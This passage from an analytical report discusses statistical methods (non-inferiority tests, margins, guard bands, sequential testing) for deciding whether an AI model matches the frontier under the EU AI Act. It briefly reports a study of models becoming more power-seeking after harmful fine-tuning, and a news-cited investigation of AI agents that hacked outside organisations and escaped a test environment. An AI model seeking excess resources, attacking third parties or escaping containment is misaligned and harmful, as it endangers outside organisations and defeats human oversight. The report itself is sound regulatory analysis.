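Whether a model counts as a match could also depend on how many people had voted. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the extra votes tighten the confidence intervals and stabilize ranks faster. A newly released model typically starts with few votes, a wide interval and many ties. If a tie with the leader counted as a match, such a model could match the frontier in its first week and fall short a month later, even though its ability and score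 had not changed.

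## Match as a shortfall smaller than a fixed margin

Before any testing, a regulator can set a margin, which is how far a candidate may fall behind the reference model and still count as a match. The regulator can then use a non-inferiority test to assess whether the candidate's true shortfall is smaller than the margin. Medical researchers use such tests for drugs that are cheaper or safer than the standard treatment and would be worth having even if they worked slightly less well.

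### How the test works

Suppose the regulator sets a margin of 5 points. In the earlier example, with 365 and 355 correct answers out of 500, the measured shortfall is 2 points and its paired standard error is 2.0 points. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the measured shortfall, from −1.3 to +5.3 points, where a negative number means that the candidate is ahead. The upper end falls below the true shortfall in 5% of repetitions, so comparing the upper end with the margin is a one-sided test at the 5% level.

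There are three possible answers:

- Match: the whole interval lies below the margin.
- No match: the whole interval lies above the margin.
- Inconclusive: the interval contains the margin.

In the example, the interval barely includes the 5-point margin, so the result is inconclusive. If the standard error stayed the same, the candidate would need at least 357 correct answers to establish a match, and 323 or fewer would establish that it does not match.

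The regulator must also set the error rate in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI models that make decisions, uses a stricter one-sided level of 2.5%, which corresponds to a 95% interval. At that level, the upper end of the interval in the example rises to 5.9 points.

The test is one-sided because the AI Act covers models that "match or exceed" the frontier, so only a shortfall can keep a candidate out of the class. A two-sided equivalence test instead checks whether the gap is smaller than the margin in both directions. In the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), two models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. A candidate 10 points ahead would fail this test even though it belongs in the class.

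Equivalence tests suit cases where a difference in either direction matters. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used one to check that models scored about the same in both languages. All 12 models tested had equivalent scores within a margin of 10 points, although four showed a statistically significant difference, of at most 4.8 points. Similarly, with enough questions, a regulator could show that a candidate is one point behind the reference model and still correctly find that it matches within a 5-point margin.

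### What the test assumes at the start

A non-inferiority test assumes that the candidate falls short by at least the margin, and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong evidence against it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that equivalence tests likewise shift the burden of proof, so that someone has to demonstrate sameness. A regulator could instead assume that the candidate is within the margin and require evidence of a larger shortfall. Both versions use the same interval and give different answers only when the result is inconclusive.

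The table shows how often each answer would occur with a 5-point margin, assuming that V, the variance of the question-by-question difference between the models, is 0.16. V has this value, for example, when both models score 80% and their results have a correlation of 0.5.

| True shortfall | Questions | Match | Inconclusive | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 55% | 45% | under 1% |
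| 3 points | 198 | 17% | 82% | 1% |
| 5 points | 198 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 10 points | 198 | under 1% | 45% | 55% |
| None | 2,000 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 3 points | 2,000 | 72% | 28% | under 1% |
| 5 points | 2,000 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 10 points | 2,000 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

With 198 questions, a regulator who assumes a shortfall until the data show otherwise would exclude an equally able model from the class 45% of the time. A regulator who assumes a match would include a model that is 10 points behind, also 45% of the time. A test this small often fails to overturn a false starting assumption. With 2,000 questions, the starting assumption matters only for models whose true shortfall is close to the margin. Which assumption is right under the AI Act depends on who bears the legal burden of proof.

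### How many questions a margin requires

To establish a match, the measured shortfall plus z_α standard errors must be less than the margin, where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% error rate. If the two models are equally able, the measured shortfall varies around zero, and it stays below z_β standard errors with a probability equal to the test's power. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The margin therefore has to be at least z_α + z_β standard errors wide. Since the standard error is √(V/n), the number of questions needed is

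n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / margin², or about 6.18 × V / margin².

Miller's formula for detecting a difference has the same form, with 1.96 in place of 1.645. If the candidate is truly a little behind, the margin in the formula shrinks to the distance between the true shortfall and the margin. With V at 0.16, this gives:

| Margin | Questions if the models are equal | Questions if the candidate is 1 point behind |
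|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 120 |
| 7 points | 200 | 275 |
| 5 points | 400 | 620 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 9,900 |

Solving the formula for the margin gives the smallest margin a test can support. This is about 7 points for GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, and 4.4 points for a 500-question test. With a narrower margin, an equally able candidate would fail to demonstrate a match more than 20% of the time.

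V depends mainly on how often the two models disagree. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which calculates test sizes for comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself, finds that disagreement matters more than the difficulty of the test. With a 2-point margin, two of the disagreement rates in its data, 14.0% and 4.8%, would require about 2,160 and 740 questions. In the example with 500 questions, the reference model and the candidate disagree on 20% of the questions, so separately developed models may need larger tests than a model and its copy.

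The same paper warns against confusing the number of questions needed to certify a match with the number needed to detect a difference, and says that detection takes more. This is right for a one-sided non-inferiority test, which has a multiplier of 6.18, compared with 7.85 for detection. But an equivalence test can fail on either side, so its multiplier is 8.56 for 80% power, and certifying a match then takes more questions than detecting a difference.

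Repeated runs also reduce V. In the 500-question example, ten runs per model could lower the standard error from 2.0 to about 1.1 points. If the measured shortfall stayed at 2 points, the interval would end at 3.7 points and the candidate would match within the 5-point margin. For questions that come in related groups, *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives a non-inferiority test of a candidate against a reference model.

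A paired gap on the proposed EU capability score has a standard error of about 0.13, so the smallest usable margin is 2.49 × 0.13, or 0.32. With GPT-4o as the reference, Mistral Large would match, because its interval ends at 0.26. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Flash would also match. GPT-4o mini, Nova Pro and Llama 3.1 405B would be inconclusive, even though Llama 3.1 405B is significantly behind GPT-4o. A margin of 0.32 is also generous, since a model could get 19 fewer GPQA questions right than GPT-4o, do equally well on everything else, and still be within it.

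### Choosing the margin

The easiest way to set a margin is to base it on the test's precision. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, but it also justifies its 2-point margin as the smallest that its paired comparisons can support. Precision is a sensible check on whether a test is long enough. As the basis for a legal standard, it has the same fault as the overlap rule, because a shorter test produces a wider margin and so allows weaker models to count as matching the frontier. The 50-task coding test suggested for the EU score would need a margin of at least 14 points.

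*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying the margin to a substantive criterion, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor, instead of a round number. A noise floor can be a reasonable basis if it doesn't depend on the length of the test. For instance, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* sets a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

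A margin based on risk would fit the AI Act's purpose better. It would be the largest shortfall that leaves the model about as dangerous as the reference. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. This is cautious in drug trials, where a finding of non-inferiority gets the drug approved. But under the Act, a match brings extra safety duties, so a regulator worried about missing dangerous models would choose a wider margin.

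The margin is hard to set because hardly anyone knows how much risk changes with a few benchmark points. The link is clearest on tests of dangerous abilities. For example, Kimi K3, unlike the leading models, achieved none of the most serious exploits on ExploitBench, and a regulator could reasonably treat that as a difference in risk. But nobody has shown what a 5-point shortfall on graduate-level science questions means for the danger a model poses.

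A fixed margin in points also allows a larger proportional increase in errors at higher scores. A drop from 55% to 50% raises the number of errors by about a ninth, while a drop from 95% to 90% doubles it. V is smaller near the top of the scale, so 198 questions can support a margin of 3.9 points when both models score 95%, but even that margin would admit a model with nearly twice as many errors as the reference. Margins on tests with scores this high should be defined in terms of errors, or on a scale that accounts for question difficulty, such as the one CAISI uses.

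### A margin in months of progress

A margin in months of progress is easier to interpret than one in points. The regulator would treat the candidate as a match if the frontier first reached the candidate's level less than, say, three months ago. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates such lags for open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, was 177 days behind.

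Whether a model matches the frontier can depend on the date it is judged. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, it was 64 days behind the frontier. With a margin of 90 days, it would have matched then but not on 3 December, although the model had not changed. The Commission's practice of judging a model at the time of notification would avoid this if the regulator applied it consistently.

The frontier also rises in steps, whenever a company releases a better model. A one-point gain may therefore cut a candidate's lag by months if it takes the candidate past an earlier leader, but otherwise it may not change the lag at all. Raschka gives no uncertainty intervals for the lags, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

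A regulator who sets the margin in months has to convert it into points on a particular test before calculating an interval. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At that rate, three months is about 6 points. But the interval for a single model is typically about 10 points wide, running from 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5 and from 148.4 to 159.3 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6. If the errors are independent, the gap between two such models is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way, so even a candidate with the same score as the reference could not be shown to match it within three months. Any errors common to both models would cancel, so the real uncertainty may be smaller.

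A more precise scale makes a fixed margin workable. On CAISI's scale, the frontier rises by roughly 60 points a month, so a three-month margin would be about 180 points, while the uncertainty in the gap between two models is only about ±40 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 460 points behind GPT-5.5, so it would clearly not match.

The lag also varies with the capability and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity than Epoch AI's average for general capability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A provider could be within a six-month margin on public tests but outside it on private ones, so the regulator has to name the test along with the margin.

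Months are probably the best available basis for setting a margin on general capability, because people can judge how long the rest of the field would take to make a candidate's shortfall irrelevant. Direct evidence about dangerous abilities should take priority where it exists. In either case, the regulator should choose the margin before choosing the number of questions.

### Tolerances already in EU documents

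The EU has written a comparison with a tolerance into its Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Under Appendix 2.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a safe reference model, typically one that has been through the full risk assessment. One benefit is that the provider then does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

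The provider must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm, and must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The new model's scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities must also all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code allows providers to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but requires them to account for uncertainty, including measurement error, by "incorporating a sufficiently wide safety margin".

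The margin of error lets a model pass with a slightly higher score, while the safety margin requires it to stay further below the limit. Some tolerance is necessary because a model exactly as capable as the reference, tested on five benchmarks, will score no higher than the reference on all five only about 3% of the time. The Code gives no number for either margin.

A non-inferiority test can reconcile them. The tolerance would be the largest increase in capability that does not materially raise the risk, and the safety margin would be 1.645 standard errors, to allow for noise. With 198 questions and V at 0.16, the safety margin is 4.7 points. If the tolerance were 2 points, the new model would have to score at least 2.7 points below the reference to pass. A test with more questions would shrink the safety margin and make it easier for a model that really is no more capable than the reference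 to pass.

The Code's tolerance is the wrong definition of "match" for the AI Act. The Code tests whether a model is no more dangerous than its reference, which requires an upper limit on capability, whereas a parity finding requires a lower limit. Passing the Code's comparison also reduces a provider's duties, while matching the frontier adds to them. The Code's idea of tying the tolerance to a material change in risk still applies.

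The annex to the European Commission's Guidelines sets a numerical margin, but for training compute. Under paragraph 123, a provider's estimate must be accurate, in its best judgement, within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission explains that precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training has finished, and expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. With a 30% margin, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 operations is compatible with a true figure from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold of 10^25.

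The 30% is a limit on measurement error and does not move the threshold, so a model trained on 1.2 × 10^25 operations is still above it. It is also too large to serve as a margin for benchmark scores, since 30% of the reference model's 73% is about 22 points. The paragraph does show that the Commission can quantify acceptable uncertainty and justify the number, which it has not yet done for capabilities.

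### Two studies that state their bounds

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, September 2026) compared a small open model with versions altered to run faster or use less memory. An AI judge rated the answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Before the run, Kaplan set the bound at 0.3 points, the smallest difference of practical interest. A version that stored the model's parameters as 4-bit numbers scored 0.01 points higher than the original, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.12, and counted as equivalent. A 3-bit version scored 0.70 points lower than the original and counted as worse.

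With fewer prompts, many comparisons were undetermined. On 40 hard problems, even a second set of answers from the unaltered model scored 0.33 points below its first set, with an interval from −0.72 to +0.07. The true difference was zero, but 40 prompts were too few to show that the model matched itself. Kaplan calculates that narrowing the overall interval from ±0.11 to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts instead of 220.

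Kaplan's October study of drift, meaning changes in a model's behavior after further training, also compares its results with a bound, but the bound was not fixed in advance. The study trained two small models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested whether they became more inclined to seek more resources or powers than a task needed. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, one model with reasoning on gave the desired answer 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. The 90% interval for this change fits within ±3 points, and the interval for a second training run fits within ±4.3 points. Showing harmful examples in the prompt to a model without this training produced a change within ±2.5 points.

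Kaplan compares these figures with a reference range of ±5 points, the working definition of "no effect" used to plan the experiments, but states that neither this range nor the bounds were fixed before the measurements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls bounds derived from the data "exclusion bounds". They rule out larger effects but do not show that the remaining ones are too small to matter. The October study's other comparisons, including one where a quarter of the advice was harmful and reasoning was off, are inconclusive because they could not rule out a change of 5 points.

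The October study also shows that a tight bound may not hold outside the conditions of the test. The model had seemed to change by no more than 3 points, but with reasoning switched off it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than its counterpart.

### The objection that any margin is arbitrary

With a 5-point margin, a candidate with a true shortfall of 4.9 points matches the frontier and one with a shortfall of 5.1 does not, though no user would notice the difference. Every threshold has this effect, including the Act's 10^25 operations. The alternatives to a fixed margin have it too, because the point-estimate rule uses a margin of zero and the overlap rule uses one that depends on the length of the test.

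A more serious worry is that researchers can get the result they want by choosing the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text through their internal components. Of 10 pairs, 5 were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), the researchers disclose that they chose a 3-point margin after seeing the data, and report that their verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, equivalent to about three of the test's 542 tasks.

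Fixing the margin before testing prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the result. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest basing it on knowledge of the field or, if it must be based on scores, on a separate part of the data. The regulator should also explain the choice and check whether a different margin would change the conclusion. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to test whether eight top-scoring models were equivalent. The stated reason was that 5 points is minor compared with the 30 to 48 points separating these models from the next group. The study plan also included checks at 3 and 7 points.

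Checking the result at several margins can show that a dispute over the margin does not affect the conclusion. In the example with 355 and 365 correct answers, the result is inconclusive at both 3 and 5 points because the interval extends to 5.3. Testing on more questions would be more useful than arguing over those two margins. At 7 points the candidate matches, so anyone proposing that margin would need a good reason.

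The Act doesn't specify a margin, and a provider could object that the Commission has no authority to add one. But the Commission has to interpret "match" somehow, and requiring a margin of zero would also be an interpretation. It could set the margin openly in a delegated act that names the benchmarks. It could also check how many companies a proposed margin would bring into the class. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, and a margin that included fifty would be hard to reconcile with a law aimed at "the most advanced" models.

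## What a regulator can do when the result is inconclusive

The candidate model answers 355 of 500 questions correctly and the reference model answers 365. The 90% interval for the candidate's true shortfall runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points, which extends past the 5-point margin, so the result is inconclusive. The Commission must still decide whether the provider has the extra duties, and the same scores can lead to different decisions depending on how much compute the provider used for training.

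### A candidate above the compute threshold

If training a model took 2 × 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 34 of the European Commission's Guidelines puts the burden of producing evidence against this presumption on the provider. Under paragraph 37, the Commission checks whether the provider's arguments are sufficiently substantiated and "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

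The Guidelines do not attach a probability to this standard. A provider can call the presumption into question without disproving it, but "manifestly" suggests that the doubt must be obvious. The wording of Article 52(2) of the Act is stricter, as the provider is expected to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk. An inconclusive result meets neither standard, because the data are compatible with the presumption.

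Read literally, Article 52(3) of the EU AI Act may not oblige the Commission to reject a provider's arguments when a test is inconclusive. The Commission must reject them if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk. A large, careful test that ends inconclusively does not demonstrate that absence, but the arguments based on it are arguably well substantiated. The article does not oblige the Commission to accept them either, and because the provider bears the burden, rejection is more likely. This is an interpretation, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

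Statistically, the safest way to rebut the presumption is to show that the whole interval lies above the margin, which on this test requires a measured shortfall of about 8.3 points. This is even harder before training has finished, when a provider may already have to notify the Commission and can offer only forecasts. If forecasts of the candidate's score are typically off by 3 points, the standard error of the gap rises from 2.0 to 3.6 points, and the forecast shortfall would have to be 10.9 points.

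For this reason, the European Commission strongly advises providers to add other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. Describing the model's safeguards will not help, because under paragraph 40, measures that reduce the risks are not grounds for leaving a model out of the class.

Above the threshold, an inconclusive result favours classification, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the provider has had the duties since the model first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. Before a rejection, the provider can read a draft of the decision, see its file and respond, and the Commission must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for any of this, so a slow decision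 prolongs the duties.

### A candidate below the compute threshold

Suppose a model with the same scores took only 8 × 10^24 operations to train. No presumption applies, so the Commission would need to designate the model on the ground that its capabilities or impact are "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities. The Act does not specify who must prove equivalence. The natural interpretation is that the Commission must, because it would be imposing duties the provider does not otherwise have.

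Whether a tie is enough also depends on how "equivalent" is interpreted. If it means that the shortfall has been shown to be smaller than the margin, the candidate does not qualify, because its interval extends past 5 points. The Commission could reply that the Act requires an overall judgement based on the criteria in Annex XIII, in which a close score is one factor among several. That seems right, but the tie would then be supporting evidence and not a sufficient ground on its own.

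According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission should be able to designate a model that meets the requirements if nobody knew this before or the provider failed to notify the Commission. A provider that breached its duty under the Act to notify can be fined, and its other duties apply from the moment the model met the requirements, whereas after an ordinary designation they start when the provider learns of the decision. A statistical tie would be a particularly weak basis for imposing a fine and backdated duties.

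No contested classification appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear how strictly the Commission applies "manifestly" in practice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that present systemic risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The question in that case is whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, not how a model should be classified.

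### How measurement science handles limits

Inspectors who check scales, food or vehicle speeds against a legal limit have the same problem when a measurement falls close to the limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106, distinguishes the limit on the true value from the measured value at which the inspector acts. The distance between the two is called the guard band.

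Inspectors who use no guard band pass an item if its measured value is within the limit, a rule the guide calls simple acceptance, or shared risk. Very close to the limit, the decision is wrong up to half the time, so users of this rule normally check first that the measurement is precise enough. One rule for checking measuring instruments requires two standard errors to be no more than a third of the permitted error. Applied by analogy to a 5-point margin, that would require a standard error of at most 0.83 points, and so a test of about 2,900 questions. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the British body that accredits laboratories, warns that simple acceptance is not a valid decision rule on its own, because a valid rule must explain the role of measurement uncertainty.

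With guarded acceptance, the measured value must be inside the limit by a set distance. If that distance is two standard errors, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of violating the limit. LabRulez gives an example from Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, in which a batch that should contain 16% to 18% nickel measures 16.1%. The batch passes under simple acceptance but fails if the laboratory wants high confidence and therefore requires 16.2% to 17.8%.

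Guarded rejection protects the party being inspected, and inspectors use it when they want clear evidence before imposing a penalty. In an example from the OIML guide, a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is 107 km/h or more.

The guide's other example concerns nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth but that occurs naturally in some animals. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory measures ten samples prepared close to that concentration, finds a standard deviation of 0.20, and treats an animal's sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more. A suspect sample still has to go through a confirmation procedure.

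For a parity finding with a 5-point margin, a guard band of 1.645 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, gives these rules:

| Who gets the benefit of the doubt | Correct answers, out of 500, at which a model enters the class |
|---|---|
| The public: the regulator exempts only clear shortfalls | 324 |
| Neither side: no guard band | 340 |
| The provider: the regulator classifies only clear matches | 357 |

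With 355 correct answers, the candidate is in the class under the first two rules but not under the third. The first rule fits the presumption, since the provider has to prove a shortfall. The third fits designation, which resembles the speeding ticket. Measurement science cannot determine which rule to use, and the guide describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision. Under the guide, the inspector should still state the rule before measuring.

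The analogy is limited because the guide assumes that the inspector is measuring a single quantity and has already corrected for known systematic errors. A guard band allows for random error, so it does not protect against systematic errors such as those caused by agent software that handicaps the candidate.

### The costs of the two mistakes

One way to decide who should get the benefit of the doubt is to compare the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the candidate truly matches the frontier, C_include the cost of including a model that does not match, and C_exclude the cost of leaving out a model that does. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of classifying the candidate is (1 − p) × C_include, and the expected cost of leaving it out is p × C_exclude. Classifying is cheaper when

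(1 − p) × C_include < p × C_exclude.

Solving for p gives the rule

classify if p > C_include / (C_include + C_exclude).

The threshold is 1/5, or 20%, if wrongly leaving out a model is four times as bad as wrongly including one, and 80% if the reverse is true. The next table applies both thresholds to the candidate, assuming that every true shortfall was equally plausible before the test.

| Margin | Probability of a match | Wrong exclusion costs four times as much | Wrong inclusion costs four times as much |
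|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16% | Leave out | Leave out |
| 3 points | 69% | Classify | Leave out |
| 5 points | 93% | Classify | Classify |

With the 5-point margin, the result is inconclusive only because the test requires 95% confidence. A regulator that wanted only to minimise expected harm would classify the candidate as matching the frontier unless wrongly including it did about 14 times as much harm as wrongly excluding it. With a 3-point margin, the choice depends on the relative harm of the two errors, so a dispute about harm may actually be a dispute about the margin, or the reverse.

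The harm from wrongly including or excluding a model is hard to estimate in euros. Wrong inclusion makes a company pay for evaluations, reporting and security that its model does not need. This costs less if the company already has a model in the class, because the European Commission notes that a provider may be able to develop some safeguards once and apply them to all its models. Wrong exclusion matters only if the model contributes to serious harm that the duties would have prevented, which is probably unlikely for any one model, but the harm could be enormous. Wrong inclusion is also easier to correct, because the Commission can release a company from its duties later, while nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them.

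The rule is crude in that it treats accepting a candidate 5.1 points behind as just as serious a mistake as accepting one 15 points behind. In practice, wrongly accepting or rejecting a candidate does less harm the closer it is to the margin. Candidates near the margin also take the most testing to resolve, so past some point more testing isn't worth the money.

### Precaution and legal certainty

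People who favour classifying doubtful models can point out that the Act addresses harm that may spread through many products at once, so waiting for proof could mean acting only after the harm has happened. Including a doubtful model also helps the regulator find out what the model can do, because a provider in the class has to evaluate its model and report serious incidents. Leaving the model out may produce no new information. A provider that wants to stay out of the class also has little reason to find the best setup for its model, so the measured shortfall is more likely to be too large than too small.

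But the legislature attached the duties to models that match the frontier. Treating every unresolved case as a match would extend them to any model not shown to fall short. Like the overlap rule, this lets an authority gain power by testing badly. A company also needs to know whether it has these duties before it can plan for them. Smaller companies would suffer most, because they are least able to pay for a test large enough to show that their models fall short.

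The European Commission accepts that legal certainty and proportionality limit its powers. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how it conducts evaluations, gives both as reasons for specifying in each case what access a provider must grant.

The objection about legal certainty is weak above the compute threshold. A provider can estimate its training compute in advance, so it knows it will have to rebut the presumption. The legislature has also already placed the risk of doubt on the provider. Below the threshold, a provider has no such warning, and the objection is much stronger. Precaution is then a good reason to investigate a doubtful model quickly, but it is a poor reason to designate the model when the result is inconclusive.

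### More testing

The most obvious response to an inconclusive result is to collect more data. If the candidate's true shortfall is 2 points and the margin is 5, about 1,400 questions give an 80% chance of establishing a match. If four fifths of the variance comes from differences between runs, as Wang found on a set of math problems, ten runs per model on the existing 500 questions would give an 88% chance. But if the true shortfall is 4.5 points, the test would need about 49,000 questions for the same 80% chance. The regulator doesn't know the true shortfall, so it should set a maximum size for the test before it begins.

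The AI Office has limited legal power to run such tests. *Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance, and the Act's scientific panel can ask it to do so. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of models already in the class.

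A candidate above the compute threshold stays in the class until the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, so the Office can evaluate it under the second heading. For a candidate below the threshold, the Office can use only the first heading, and it is debatable whether that heading applies. The Office could argue that a model that matches the frontier is in the class by law, so testing the model's capabilities is part of checking whether the provider complies. The provider could answer that this assumes what the test is supposed to establish, and that under the Guidelines it had no duty to notify. The Office can often avoid this argument by testing the model through the provider's public service or, if the model is open-weight, by downloading it.

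Where Article 92 does apply, the implementing regulation lets the European Commission request the model's weights, or as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which helps because some models score lower when their servers are busy. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the evaluation. The provider is then less likely to learn the questions, so the Office can reuse them for the next candidate.

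A paired comparison requires answers from the reference model as well as the candidate. The company that makes the reference model is not a party to the dispute, and a request for access must state its legal basis and purpose, so the Office may be unable to demand access merely to assess a competitor. It would be simpler for the Office to test leading models routinely when they are released and store their answers. It could then also compare a candidate with the frontier as it stood when the provider submitted its notification, even if the case takes months.

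Staffing also limits how much testing the regulator can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. If tens of models pass the threshold and many providers contest the presumption, the unit could not run a long series of tests for each model. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in at least the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the most experienced evaluators.

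### Compute and the other criteria

The Commission can also base its decision on evidence other than scores, such as how far the training compute exceeds the threshold or, in a designation, the criteria in Annex XIII. If the amount of compute is unknown, Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Commission can use the cost, duration or energy consumption of the training instead.

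The Commission can use compute to defend the presumption as well as to create it, if it looks only at how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider may object that this counts compute twice. However, the presumption depends only on whether the model is above that threshold, so whether it used 1.1 or 20 times that amount is further information about its likely ability.

The Office can use Bayesian methods to calculate how much weight to give this information. Suppose that models just above the threshold trail the frontier by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that models far above it trail by 3 points on average, with the same standard deviation. These figures are invented, but the Office could estimate real ones from earlier models. Given the measured shortfall of 2 points on the 500-question test, the probability that the true shortfall is within 5 points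 is 85% for a candidate just above the threshold and 94% for one far above it. With the same measured shortfall on a 100-question test, the probabilities would be 43% and 78%.

Compute therefore affects the decision less when the test is better. It is a reasonable way to decide a case when test results are inconclusive, but a bad substitute for testing. It is also least reliable for models that reach high scores with unusually little compute, which are the ones the Commission would need to designate.

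### A decision with a review date

A third option is to decide on the present evidence and reassess later. The frontier moves so quickly that an unchanged candidate would typically be clearly behind the newest models three months after a tie, if measured on a scale as precise as CAISI's.

The candidate model may have changed since it was tested. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a review has to test the current version. The review should also consider how dangerous the model is in itself, not just relative to other models, since a model that could help someone attack a power grid can still do so after a competitor releases a better one.

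Under the Act, the right to ask for a reassessment after six months covers only designated models, so a provider whose rebuttal has failed does not have it. The Commission could presumably still offer that provider a review by setting a date for one in its rejection. If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, it requires the provider to notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, and it can still designate the model later.

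If a test is inconclusive and the candidate is above the threshold, it seems best to keep it in the class and set a date for a new comparison. This follows the presumption and limits how long a mistaken classification lasts. If the candidate is below the threshold and merely tied, the European Commission should leave it out, request information and set a date for a new comparison, unless other Annex XIII criteria justify designation. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures under its implementing regulation, such as keeping a model off the market. These require a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, which is harder to make while the model's status is in doubt.

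### Retesting until the result is favourable

More testing and later reviews both make it possible to repeat tests until one gives the desired result. Suppose a candidate's true shortfall is exactly at the margin, so it still counts as a match. A single test with a 5% error rate has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the candidate falls short. If the provider runs five independent tests and submits the most favorable one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten tests it is 40%. Under the point-estimate rule, a candidate as able as the reference scores below it about half the time, so three tests give the provider an 88% chance of at least one score that would keep the candidate out of the class. An authority that repeated its tests until one showed a match would wrongly find a match just as often.

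The European Commission has some protection against selective reporting. It can use Article 91 to ask for every test a provider has run, and it can fine the provider for an incomplete answer. It can also reverse an acceptance that rested on substantially incomplete information. A request for reassessment needs a new reason, and another run of the same test on an unchanged model arguably does not qualify.

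Adding questions to an existing test and checking the result after each batch is less obviously wrong, but it also inflates the error rate, because each check gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. If the Office analyses the data after 500, 1,000 and 1,500 questions, and stops as soon as the usual 90% interval falls below the margin, a candidate exactly at the margin has about a 10% chance of passing as a demonstrated match, instead of 5%.

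Sequential testing, which medical researchers use to end drug trials early, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With three equally spaced analyses, the interval has to extend 1.99 standard errors either side instead of 1.645 to keep the overall error rate at 5%. In the example, the upper end of this wider interval is at 6.0 points after 500 questions. If the measured shortfall stays at 2 points, the upper end falls to 4.8 after 1,000 questions, and the Office can stop and report a match. If the test runs to the full 1,500 questions, the standard is slightly stricter than it would be with a single planned analysis. The measured shortfall has to be below 2.7 points instead of 3.1.

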